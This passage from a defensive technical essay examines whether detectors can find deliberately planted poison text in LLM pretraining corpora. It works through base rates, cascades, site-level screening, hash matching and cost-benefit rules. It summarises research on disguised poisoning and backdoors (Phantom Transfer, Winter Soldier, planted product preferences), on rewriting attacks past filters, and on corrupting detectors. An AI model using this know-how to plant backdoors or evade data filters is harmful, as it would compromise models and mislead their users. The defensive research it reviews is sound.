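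Testing on later articles is a common way to make an evaluation more realistic, but here it revealed almost nothing, presumably because the publishers' styles had hardly changed. A developer who tests a seeding detector on next month's output from the same propaganda network could be falsely reassured for the same reason.

Security researchers often run into this problem. Arp and colleagues tested a detector of malicious Android apps whose harmless examples came from Google's app store. Its recall was 96% when the malicious apps came from Chinese stores, but 85% when they also came from Google's. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, a drop that most readers would not have found alarming. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

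Of the 30 security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, 90% had at least some bias in how they sampled their data, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits. The review cites earlier work by Sommer and Paxson on intrusion detection for the point that real network traffic varies widely. A low false positive rate achieved at a given threshold on a test set may therefore be hard to reproduce on a live network. The web is at least as varied, so a developer should set a seeding detector's threshold on a random sample of the corpus.

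To check for shortcuts, a developer can train the detector on text from all known seeders but one, test it on text from the one left out, and repeat this for each seeder. A detector that recognises only its training sources will do badly. But few seeders are known, and they are the ones who disclosed their work or were careless enough for someone to find it.

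## Can the search be arranged so that rarity matters less?

A detector that classifies one document at a time has to overcome odds of 60 million to one with a single result. A developer can instead combine several results, from the same document or from a group of related ones, or search only the part of the corpus most likely to contain planted text. Any of these methods can greatly raise precision without a better detector, provided that errors don't cluster.

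### Several detectors in a row

In a cascade, each detector checks only the documents that the previous one flagged. Cheap detectors go first, so the expensive ones have little to read. Suppose a developer runs three detectors over the worked corpus, each with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the worked detector's. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Stage | Documents checked | Seeded documents flagged | Legitimate documents flagged | Flags that are correct |
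|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 billion | 238 | 150 million | 1 in 632,000 |
| 2 | 150 million | 226 | 1.5 million | 1 in 6,600 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 214 | 15,000 | 1 in 71 |

The final precision is 1.4%, almost a thousand times the worked detector's. Each detector has a likelihood ratio of 95, and independent ratios multiply in the odds form of Bayes' rule, so the three detectors together have a ratio of about 857,000. At a minute per document, one person could read the remaining 15,000 documents in about six weeks, compared with 125 years for those the worked detector flags.

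The cascade loses recall at every stage, because a document that one detector misses never reaches the next. Here recall falls from 95% to 90% and then 86%, so 36 seeded documents go undetected, compared with 25 for the worked detector. The loss is smaller if the detectors tend to miss the same documents, but a cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its weakest stage.

The table's false-positive counts are much too low because they assume that the detectors' errors are independent, so a legitimate document that fools the first detector is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In practice, an essay accusing AI companies of lying will probably look suspicious to any detector trained on sabotage. Suppose each detector wrongly flags half of a group of 15 million legitimate documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, and slightly under 1% of all other documents, so that its average stays at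 1%. If all three detectors flag one in eight of the difficult documents, the cascade ends with 1.9 million false flags instead of 15,000, and only one flag in 8,800 is correct. Testing the three detectors separately would give the same error rates as before, so a developer has to test the whole cascade.

Language models are an obvious choice for the later stages, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to benchmark questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so switching to better models may not help.

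*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. A cascade needs every stage to agree, not just a majority, but it also relies on errors being independent.

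One way to reduce the overlap is to train each detector on the previous one's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the classifier that rechecked their keyword list's flags for biological weapons, and they ran the cascade on real pretraining text. In the final stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents. The classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96% at a very cautious threshold of about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

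O'Brien and colleagues note that the second stage lowers false positives but raises false negatives. At the cautious setting, the added false negatives set back their goal only slightly. The average score on two tests of weapons-related knowledge was 39.7% without filtering, 29.9% with the keyword list alone and 30.5% with the cascade. But they were looking for a topic, and a list of technical terms works well as a first stage for that. Seeded text has no vocabulary of its own, so it's unclear what test could use little compute, discard 90% of a corpus and keep nearly all the seeded documents.

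### Judging sites instead of documents

A second way to combine evidence is to judge a website, an account or a burst of posting as a unit. Suppose a weak detector flags 50% of seeded documents and 1% of legitimate ones. The developer flags any site of 50 documents on which the detector flags 10 or more. A legitimate site averages half a flag. If errors are independent, its chance of reaching 10 is:

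sum, for k from 10 to 50, of C(50, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00000000007

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of 50. The result is about 7 in 100 billion. A site whose 50 documents are all seeded averages 25 flags, and the screen misses such a site about 3 times in a million.

If the worked corpus consisted entirely of 50-document sites, it would have 300 million sites, and the 250 seeded documents could fill five of them. The rule would almost certainly catch all five and flag no legitimate sites, even though this detector has a likelihood ratio of only 50, compared with 900 for the worked detector.

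The calculation fails for a legitimate site devoted to one subject. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of the pages on a site about the dangers of AI, the site has a 56% chance of reaching 10 flags. If one site in a thousand is like this, the detector's average false positive rate hardly changes, but the rule flags about 167,000 legitimate sites along with the five seeded ones. Deleting every flagged site would also remove 8.3 million legitimate documents, most of which the detector had not flagged individually.

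Raising the threshold to 25 flags would cut the expected number of wrongly flagged sites to below one, but the rule would then catch only 56% of seeded sites. It would also fail on any subject where the detector wrongly flags half the pages or more. A developer could instead compare each site with others on the same subject, which requires knowing the normal flag rate for every subject.

Apple once designed a system to find known images of child sexual abuse in people's iCloud photo libraries, grouping matches by account. The system would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or crops the image, and compare it with a list. Apple (2021) reported three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photographs. The company cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million and planned to ignore an account until about 30 images matched,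 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. If errors were independent, that threshold would be enough even for a library of 5 million photos.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, give a reason to doubt that false matches are independent. They tested Apple's function on photographs of celebrities' faces and found different pictures with identical codes after hashing only about 65,000 images. The function's codes are 96 bits long, but on faces they distinguished images about as well as an ideal 31-bit code. A library full of portraits might therefore produce clusters of false matches, much as a site about AI risk would. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that requiring many matches can greatly reduce false alarms. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security.

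Grouping by site also doesn't help detect a campaign of scattered single posts. If the seeder puts one comment on each of 250 sites, the average rises from half a flag per site to about one, and practically no site reaches 10. Graf and colleagues assumed this kind of seeder in their HalfLife analysis. The developer would have to group comments by account or shared template, for example, or look for an unusual number of similar comments in one week. A comment's author and time are in the page's code, so the developer would need to record them before an extractor reduces the page to plain text.

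Developers already block entire sites by name, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network, but someone has to identify those sites first. No published study appears to have tested whether counting flags by site or account can find unknown seeders in pretraining text.

### Looking for what planted examples share

A small number of poisoned examples scattered through a dataset can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Li and colleagues built TraceGuard, their filter for image-text data, on this idea. It looks for patterns across the whole collection, so it doesn't depend on any single example looking wrong.

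It uses pretrained models to turn every image and caption into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. It then takes six measurements of each example. Some test whether images that look alike also have similar captions. Others measure how often a phrase recurs across the collection, or test whether a caption fits its image's neighbours better once a phrase is deleted.

TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings and looks for a group of examples that are near the top of several of them. It then refines the group, for instance by finding phrases that recur inside it but are uncommon elsewhere, and adding every other example that contains one. The size of the group determines how much TraceGuard removes, so the developer doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

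On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones, while the best of the three other filters in the same tests removed 46.9% and 23.0%. In 13 of the 19 attack set-ups, the attack worked at most 1% of the time after filtering.

High recall did not always stop an attack. Against one attack on image-text models, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate was 93% before filtering and 94% after. In a separate run with every poisoned example removed, the rate fell below 2%. To stop an attack, a filter must leave fewer poisoned examples than the attack needs, whatever percentage it removes.

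The tests on clean data are the most relevant to web text, which may contain little or no planted content. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean collections with a single source, and 20% from a clean mixture of four sources. The four sources supplied equal numbers of examples, but TraceGuard removed 41% of the examples from one and 6% from another. A web corpus mixes far more than four sources, and removing 20% of the corpus in the worked example would mean losing 3 billion documents.

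Part of the problem is that TraceGuard is designed to remove the top-ranked 1% of examples even when no group stands out. For the corpus in the worked example, that would be 150 million documents, ten times as many as the example's detector flags.

TraceGuard's performance on rare poison is also uncertain. Li and colleagues tested it against one attack at four poison rates between zero and 5%, and it found none of the poison at any of them, though it still removed 10% of each collection. In the main comparison, however, it caught every poisoned example of the same attack, even though the published figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. Something about the collection other than the poison rate must explain the different results. Even 0.3% is about 180,000 times the prevalence in the worked corpus.

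Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard only on images and text, in collections of up to about 600,000 examples. Several of its measurements compare an image with its caption and have no direct equivalent for a web page. Its search for uncommon phrases that recur among suspicious examples could be adapted to text, but many innocent documents also share uncommon phrases, such as a slogan or a line from a press release.

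### Matching known material

A developer who already has a copy of some planted material can search the training data for it. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The developer compares the hash of each file with a list of hashes of known planted files. Two different files practically never share a hash by accident, so if the list is correct, false positives are close to zero however rare the planted material is. But changing a single character or pixel changes the hash completely, so the search finds only exact copies of files already on the list.

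The best-documented search of this kind in AI training data was for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The search was a cascade, as an article in the AI Incident Database describes. LAION's own classifier for unsafe images selected the entries to check. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, then compared those images with lists of known abuse images, and outside organisations checked the matches. Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that the researchers never looked at the images. According to The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image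 Generators* (2023), they examined about 32 million entries, or 0.6% of the dataset. 404 Media reports that the search found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

The confirmed images made up one entry in 5.8 million, only about ten times the prevalence of seeded text in the worked corpus. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also have flagged 5.8 million legitimate entries. The researchers could find such rare images with confidence because child protection organisations had spent years building the lists.

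LAION took the dataset down the same month and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes matching the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations, plus about 3,100 from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. Many of the other links probably no longer worked, since these organisations try to get such images taken down.

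LAION also removed any entry whose image the classifier scored above 0.95 for being unsafe and whose caption contained suspicious keywords. This broader rule removed 65 million entries, about 29,000 for every link on the hash lists. It may have caught illegal images that nobody had listed, but there is no way to tell how many. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough, and it recommends that anyone who builds a web dataset obtain the hash lists.

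Thiel and LAION disagree about what the counts mean. The Stanford report, as quoted by IT World Canada, calls its own figure a "significant undercount" because the industry's hash lists are incomplete and many images had gone offline. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The number is a reasonable upper bound for listed images that were still online, but not for unlisted images, which hash matching would miss.

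Thiel extended the search with a nearest-neighbour search, which starts from a known item and retrieves the most similar items in the dataset. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 hash matches led to 2,773 similar candidates, of which 88 (about 3%) were further matches. Across the whole dataset, confirmed images made up only one in 5.8 million entries. Targets are much more common near a known example, so even a mediocre detector can have useful precision there.

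The same methods work less well on text. A hash of an entire web page changes if the site adds a date or a menu item, so a developer has to match passages instead. Waight and colleagues matched passages in real pretraining text when they searched for Chinese state-coordinated articles. But a news report or fact-check that quotes a planted passage also matches it, a source of false positives that the image search didn't have.

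There also seems to be no shared list of seeded text like the hash lists used in child protection, and a list would be useless against Poison Fountain, which generates a new document for every request. Nearest-neighbour search might catch the new pages if they resemble old ones, but Poison Fountain's articles also resemble ordinary news.

### Using a document's source and history

LAION could match hashes without opening any images because it had already computed a hash for every image in early 2023. It did so because Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker could poison a dataset of links by buying expired web domains and changing what the links led to. Anyone who downloads the dataset can use the stored hashes to reject images that have changed since then. Because this check only tests whether an image has changed, it works equally well on poison that looks normal.

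Graf and colleagues propose three defences for text that also use information about where a passage came from. They tested none of them.

One option is to separate comments from the main text of a page and either remove them or filter them more strictly, so that a planted comment no longer benefits from the quality of the article above it. Separating comments also narrows the search. Suppose that all 250 seeded documents in the worked example are pages with planted comments, and that 3.4% of the corpus has comments, the share that Graf and colleagues found in the raw crawl. Running the example's detector only on those 510 million pages would cut false positives from 15 million to 510,000. About one flag in 2,300 would be correct, instead of one in 67,000.

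Removing all comments would stop this kind of seeder without a detector, and the German corpus RefinedGAW already leaves them out. But on a forum or a question-and-answer site, users write nearly all the useful text, so an extractor would have to distinguish discussions that are a page's main content from comments under an article.

The second proposal is to flag pages that let anyone post without an account, or give them less weight in training. With weighting, a developer doesn't have to choose between keeping a document and deleting it. If a developer samples such pages half as often, 250 planted comments have roughly the effect of 125. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded. The legitimate text on those pages also counts for half as much. Much of that loss would fall on blogs, since 85% of the pages with comments ran on WordPress,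 a popular program for building blogs and other sites. Graf and colleagues tested private copies of WordPress with its default settings and could post comments automatically without logging in.

The third is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. Most new comments are legitimate, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it could still make a good stage in a cascade because it doesn't depend on wording. Every detector that relies on wording may wrongly flag an essay that criticises AI companies, but that essay is no more likely than another page to have gained a comment since last month. A sudden increase in similar comments across many sites would be stronger evidence and could expose a scattered campaign that counts by site would miss.

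Comparing crawls works only for pages that a crawler had visited before the seeder altered them. A new page has no earlier copy, so the method can't help against a network like Pravda, which publishes on its own sites.

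## What happens when seeders adapt to the detector?

A seeder can rewrite planted text until a detector stops flagging it, which lowers the detector's recall. The false positive rate doesn't fall, because it depends on the text other people write. The next table uses the corpus and detector from the worked example and changes only the detector's recall.

| Recall | Seeded documents flagged | Seeded documents left in | Legitimate documents flagged | Flags that are correct |
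|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 25 | 15 million | 1 in 67,000 |
| 50% | 125 | 125 | 15 million | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10% | 25 | 225 | 15 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 on average | about 250 | 15 million | 1 in 60 million |

In the last row, the detector flags seeded and legitimate documents equally often, so a flag is no evidence at all.

If recall falls from 90% to 10%, precision falls to a ninth of what it was. This matters little to a developer who wanted people to read the flags, since only one flag in 67,000 was correct before the fall, already too few for reading them to be practical. A developer who deletes flagged documents unread loses more, because the detector still removes 15 million legitimate documents but now leaves 225 seeded ones instead of 25. Based on the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, 225 seeded documents may be enough to cause harm, while 25 probably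 are not.

The developer can recover some recall by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also flags more legitimate text. A cascade helps the seeder in one respect, since planted text gets through if it fools any one stage. Recall may be lower than published figures when the seeder knows the filter. Li and colleagues, for example, list adaptive attacks among the remaining limits of their TraceGuard filter.

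### Text that looks natural

Even before seeders adapt, ordinary curation filters barely distinguish planted comments from natural ones. In the HalfLife analysis by Graf and colleagues, the filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones. If every removed page counts as flagged for seeding, the filters have a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

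Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier ones had survived filtering. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly, presumably because the filters mostly evaluated the page around each comment.

Someone who writes a whole page has more influence over its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) changed the style of 100,000 web pages while trying to keep their information the same, then rescored them with three classifiers that developers use to select educational text. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages rose from a failing score to a passing one. None of these pages was planted, but the result shows that style affects such classifiers' scores,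 and a seeder can choose the style freely.

Filters built to find poison can also fail. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested several on fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples that developers use to adjust a model after pretraining. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model to judge the examples. Both caught every example of a crude attack that relied on an odd trigger word.

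The researchers then tried a disguised attack, in which the examples read like ordinary short answers and never openly mention the person, country or religion they promote. The filters caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of these examples, even when they had a full description of the attack or a clean copy of the data for comparison. They flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset, so a flag was about as uninformative as in the last row of the table.

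### Whether disguised text still changes a model

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining text often used a conspicuous format. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote their planted text as chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could find by the speaker labels alone. Graf and colleagues tested whether the labels were necessary. They planted short comparisons that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which made up 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

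The table gives the change in percentage points from an unpoisoned model of the same size. A base model has only been through pretraining, and instruction tuning is the later training that turns it into an assistant.

| Format of the planted text | Base model, 65 million parameters | Base model, 1.3 billion | After instruction tuning, 65 million | After instruction tuning, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
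| User and assistant labels | +18.6 | +19.0 | +7.4 | +2.6 |
| "Q" and "A" labels | +18.2 | +19.3 | +8.1 | +2.2 |
| No labels | +17.7 | +18.2 | +9.0 | −0.3 |

Removing the labels made almost no difference to the base models. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models, and all of it for unlabelled text. But the gap between formats at 1.3 billion parameters is only two or three points, which could be chance. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that planted preferences in chat format persisted through later training, so the effect may not always fade as models grow.

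In these experiments, planted text made up a far larger share of the training data than it does in the worked corpus. In that corpus, 0.1% of tokens would be 15 billion, or about 300 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. A share of 0.001% still shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 11 points in the chat format, but reaching that share in the worked corpus would take 3 million comments.

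### Rewriting the whole corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This can remove planted text without anyone detecting it. Graf and colleagues tried this rewriting on several kinds of planted text, using more than 250 documents for each.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
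| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

Of the 250 seeded documents in the worked corpus, about three would keep their planted content after rewriting if it were gibberish of the first kind, compared with about 163 if it were plain claims. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, so it preserves false claims along with true ones.

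Rewriting also had mixed results against the disguised attack that Draganov and colleagues tested. They measured how often a poisoned model named the promoted subject as its favourite. For one model, paraphrasing every training answer cut that rate from 78% to 24% when the subject was Ronald Reagan, but the rate rose from 36% to 52% when the subject was the United Kingdom.

Rewriting costs more than detection because a model has to generate the entire corpus again. At the prices Ornn estimates for running a downloadable model, 15 trillion tokens of output would cost $1.8 million to $5.3 million, compared with $1.1 million for the most expensive detector priced earlier.

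### When the behaviour isn't in the text

A detector that reads documents for suspicious content relies on a visible connection between that content and what the seeder wants. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that planted text can work without one. They wanted to give the owner of a dataset a way to prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, then used an existing model to compute different text that would change a new model's parameters in much the same way as training on the secret pair.

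The new models learned to give the secret response, although it appeared nowhere in their training text. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the chance of an untouched model matching the secret this well was below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

Searching a corpus for the secret would therefore find nothing, and a person who read the planted text could not tell what it was for. But anyone could see that the text was a jumble of unrelated words. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every planted sample as low quality, so a developer who filters for quality would have removed them all without looking for seeding. The method also requires the seeder to train a model and to know the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the text less conspicuous.

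The disguised examples in *Phantom Transfer* read naturally, but they worked in fine-tuning and made up a large share of the data. Nobody appears to have shown that a small amount of natural-looking pretraining text can teach a behaviour it never mentions. If someone does, content-based detectors will be of little use against such text, and developers will have to rely on where a document came from or on testing the finished model. When Draganov and colleagues tested finished models by questioning them, this raised suspicion in every trial of a poisoned model and 30% of trials of a clean one, but it worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

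### Making the detector flag innocent text

An attacker can also try to raise the false positive rate. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) uses the term "mimicry" for making malicious data look innocent, and "red herring" for sending junk that sets off false alarms. With enough false alarms, the defender either throws away good material or switches the detector off.

Decoys would hardly affect the worked detector, because it already produces 15 million false flags and another 150,000 suspicious-looking pages would add only 1%. They could add far more, proportionally, to the workload of a more precise system. The three-stage cascade described earlier left 15,000 false flags if the detectors' errors were independent, which would take one person about six weeks to read. If 150,000 decoys got through all three stages, the reading would take well over a year. Where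 rules delete whole websites, someone could also plant suspicious comments on a legitimate site to get all of it removed.

A more serious attack corrupts the detector's training. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their target was SpamBayes, a filter that uses messages labelled as spam to learn which words are typical of spam. They added spam filled with ordinary words to its training set, and it learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The attack was conspicuous because the messages were enormous. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained over six times as many tokens as all the other email combined.

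A second, targeted version of the attack aimed to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the message, its classification changed in 60% of cases. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy before the filter learns from it. In a small trial, the defence caught every message from the broad attack and raised no false alarms, but it could not detect the targeted attack, whose effect appeared only when the competitor's bid arrived.

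The targeted version is more worrying for training text. A developer who finds planted pages will probably add them to the detector's training examples. If a seeder had written those pages in the style of a certain newspaper, or filled them with the arguments of certain critics, the updated detector might start deleting text from the real newspaper or the real critics. The seeder would then have changed the model by causing legitimate text to be removed from its corpus, and the detector's average false positive rate might hardly change. To guard against this, a developer could test each new version of the detector on a fixed sample of legitimate text and compare the results by subject and source.

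Nobody appears to have published an attack that provokes false positives in a pretraining filter. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes such attacks as quite rare even in computer security. Nelson and colleagues do cite an earlier one by Chung and Mok, on a system that generated its own rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first behaved suspiciously so that the system would flag it, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate traffic, and the system generated rules that blocked the legitimate traffic too.

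### What disguise costs the seeder

A seeder who disguises planted text may have to plant more of it. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed a roughly fixed number of documents, but the success of the disguised attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the poison's share of the data. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. If the same is true of pretraining, the seeder has to plant more as the corpus grows. Even 0.1% of the example corpus would be 15 million documents, over four times what the Pravda network published in 2024.

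The evidence that disguise makes planted text less effective is weaker. The best support comes from the HalfLife experiments, where the unlabelled text lost its effect after instruction tuning. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that planted text in ordinary prose was more effective after later training than planted chat transcripts, especially in larger models. Ordinary prose should also be harder to filter, and they conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. Draganov and colleagues likewise found that some examples that openly praised their subject worked less well than the disguised ones, which they call confusing. They had produced the two sets by different methods, so the comparison isn't clean. A seeder who also wants to persuade human readers presumably can't be too subtle, but nobody seems to have measured how much this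 limits disguise.

### Secret detectors and repeated screening

Open projects such as Olmo publish their data sources and filters, so a seeder can run the filters on their own text before planting it. Commercial developers can keep their detectors secret and change them between training runs. A seeder then can't find out whether the planted text worked until the model is finished, and may not be able to tell even then.

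This argument is plausible, but no published experiment seems to compare a detector's recall when it is secret with its recall when it is public. Secrecy can't help if the text contains nothing a detector can find. *Phantom Transfer* survived four standard methods of searching for unusual groups of examples, none of which the researchers had used when they prepared the text. Outsiders also can't check which legitimate text a secret detector deletes.

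The evidence for repeated screening is better, although it comes from images. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that subtly alter people's photos to confuse facial recognition systems trained on them. Once a company has copied an altered photo, the photo's owner can't change the alteration in that copy, but the company can keep trying new methods on it.

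Fawkes, a tool that alters photos to thwart facial recognition, came out in July 2020, and a facial recognition model published in March 2021 defeated it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also collected the output of such tools and trained a detector that recognised altered photos almost perfectly. Glaze and Nightshade alter images to disrupt AI training, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a program called LightShed that can detect and remove such changes.

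Planted text in an old crawl also can't be changed. A developer could run a detector built in 2028 on pages copied in 2026. By the earlier estimates, each pass over the example corpus would cost $16,000 to $1.1 million. Anyone can also collect Poison Fountain's output and train a detector on it, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with the photo tools.

The comparison with photos has limits. An altered photo carries a computed pattern that a later program can learn to recognise, but a false sentence in plain English may carry none. Faces also change slowly, so a company can use only old photos until it has a defence, whereas a language model needs recent text, some of which comes from seeders who have already adapted to the latest detector.

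False positives also build up if a developer adds a new detector for each new disguise and deletes whatever any of them flags. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of the worked corpus would together delete 150 million legitimate documents. A better detector also protects only models that haven't been trained yet. If it finds planted text that an existing model has learned from, the developer must retrain the model or try to correct its behaviour.

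## How precise must a detector be to be worth running?

How precise a detector must be depends on what the developer does with a flagged document. Deleting one web page does so little harm that it can make sense even when almost every flag is wrong. Falsely accusing somebody of sabotage in public can do a lot of damage, so the developer needs to be nearly certain before making an accusation.

### The break-even rule for deleting a document

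Suppose a developer deletes flagged documents unread. Each legitimate document lost costs its value as training text, v. Each seeded document removed saves the harm it would have done, d. If the detector's precision is p, deletion pays on average when:

p × d > (1 − p) × v

Solving for p gives the break-even precision:

p > v / (v + d)

Computer security researchers use the same formula. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it to set the threshold for alerts sent to security analysts, replacing the usual 50%, which is right only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies it to documents that a chatbot looks up to answer a question. If letting in a poisoned document is 20 times as harmful as blocking a good one, the system should block any document with at least a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. The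 paper treats this ratio of harms as a policy decision, since a detector can't supply it.

In pretraining, the ratio is far more extreme. If a training run costs $100 million, and we take that as the value of the 15 billion documents in the worked corpus, each document is worth about $0.007 (v). If the 250 seeded documents would together do $10 million of harm, each would do $40,000 (d). Both totals are guesses. They give a break-even precision of about one in 6 million. The worked detector's precision is one in 67,000, or 90 times the break-even level. It prevents $9 million of harm and deletes $100,000 worth of legitimate text.

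The value of v is open to dispute, because a model can be worth much more than it cost to train. If this one were worth $10 billion, the average document would be worth 67 cents, the break-even precision would be one in 60,000, and the detector in the worked example would fall just short of it. But the average overstates the loss from deleting a small share of the documents, because the remaining ones contain much of the same information.

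However, false positives can cluster on one subject, where documents are harder to replace. The rule gives every legitimate document the same value, v, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* lists a similar simplification among its assumptions. A developer could set a higher v, and so a stricter threshold, for subjects that few pages cover.

### Why rarity cancels out

Instead of looking at one flag, the developer can add up the costs and savings for the whole corpus. Deletion pays when:

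seeded documents × recall × d > legitimate documents × false positive rate × v

The number of seeded documents times d is the total harm, and the number of legitimate documents times v is the value of the corpus. Rearranging gives:

recall / false positive rate > value of the corpus / total harm

The left side is the detector's likelihood ratio, and prevalence no longer appears. If 25 seeded documents did the same $10 million of harm as 250, the detector's precision would be ten times lower, but so would the break-even precision, because each document would do ten times as much harm.

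With the assumed figures, a detector needs a likelihood ratio above 10. The next table compares the worked detector with two filters described earlier, Li and colleagues' TraceGuard and Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter. Both filters are assumed to have the same error rates when looking for seeded web text.

| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Harm prevented | Legitimate text lost | Net gain before scanning costs |
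|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked detector | 900 | $9.0 million | $0.1 million | $8.9 million |
| TraceGuard | 18 | $9.8 million | $5.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi's filter | 8 | $9.9 million | $12 million | −$2.1 million |

Deleting documents at random has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is worth doing only if the total harm from planted content exceeds the value of the corpus, in which case the developer would do better not to train on it at all.

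A fixed precision target ignores these costs. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of how to remove training problems that overlap with a model's test questions, set a 90% precision requirement in advance. Cautious estimates of precision for its similarity-based method ranged from 5% to 21% across settings, so the researchers selected none of them. At the loosest setting, reviewers confirmed that 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. By the break-even rule, a 90% target makes sense if losing a good problem costs nine times as much as keeping a contaminated one, which seems unlikely in a collection of 1.67 million problems.

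### Adding the cost of scanning

The developer also has to pay for the scan, whatever it finds. If the scan costs C and produces F flags, the break-even precision becomes:

p > (v + C/F) / (v + d)

Running a 4-billion-parameter labeller over the worked corpus would cost an estimated $420,000, as calculated earlier. With 15 million flags, that is 2.8 cents per flag, about four times the value of a document. Including this cost raises the break-even precision to one in 1.2 million, but the worked detector's precision is still 17 times as high. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed harm.

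| Total harm from 250 documents | Harm per document | Break-even precision without scanning costs | Net gain after a $420,000 scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $400 | 1 in 60,000 | −$430,000 |
| $1 million | $4,000 | 1 in 600,000 | $380,000 |
| $10 million | $40,000 | 1 in 6 million | $8.5 million |
| $100 million | $400,000 | 1 in 60 million | $89 million |

With this scan, the detector in the worked example is worth running if the total harm is above about $580,000. With the cheapest classifier priced earlier, at $16,000, the threshold is about $130,000.

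Discovering a backdoor after training could cost the developer $100 million if it has to start again. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, consider whether a developer could instead go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning began. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training text, the first one appears about 0.4% of the way through the run, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training.

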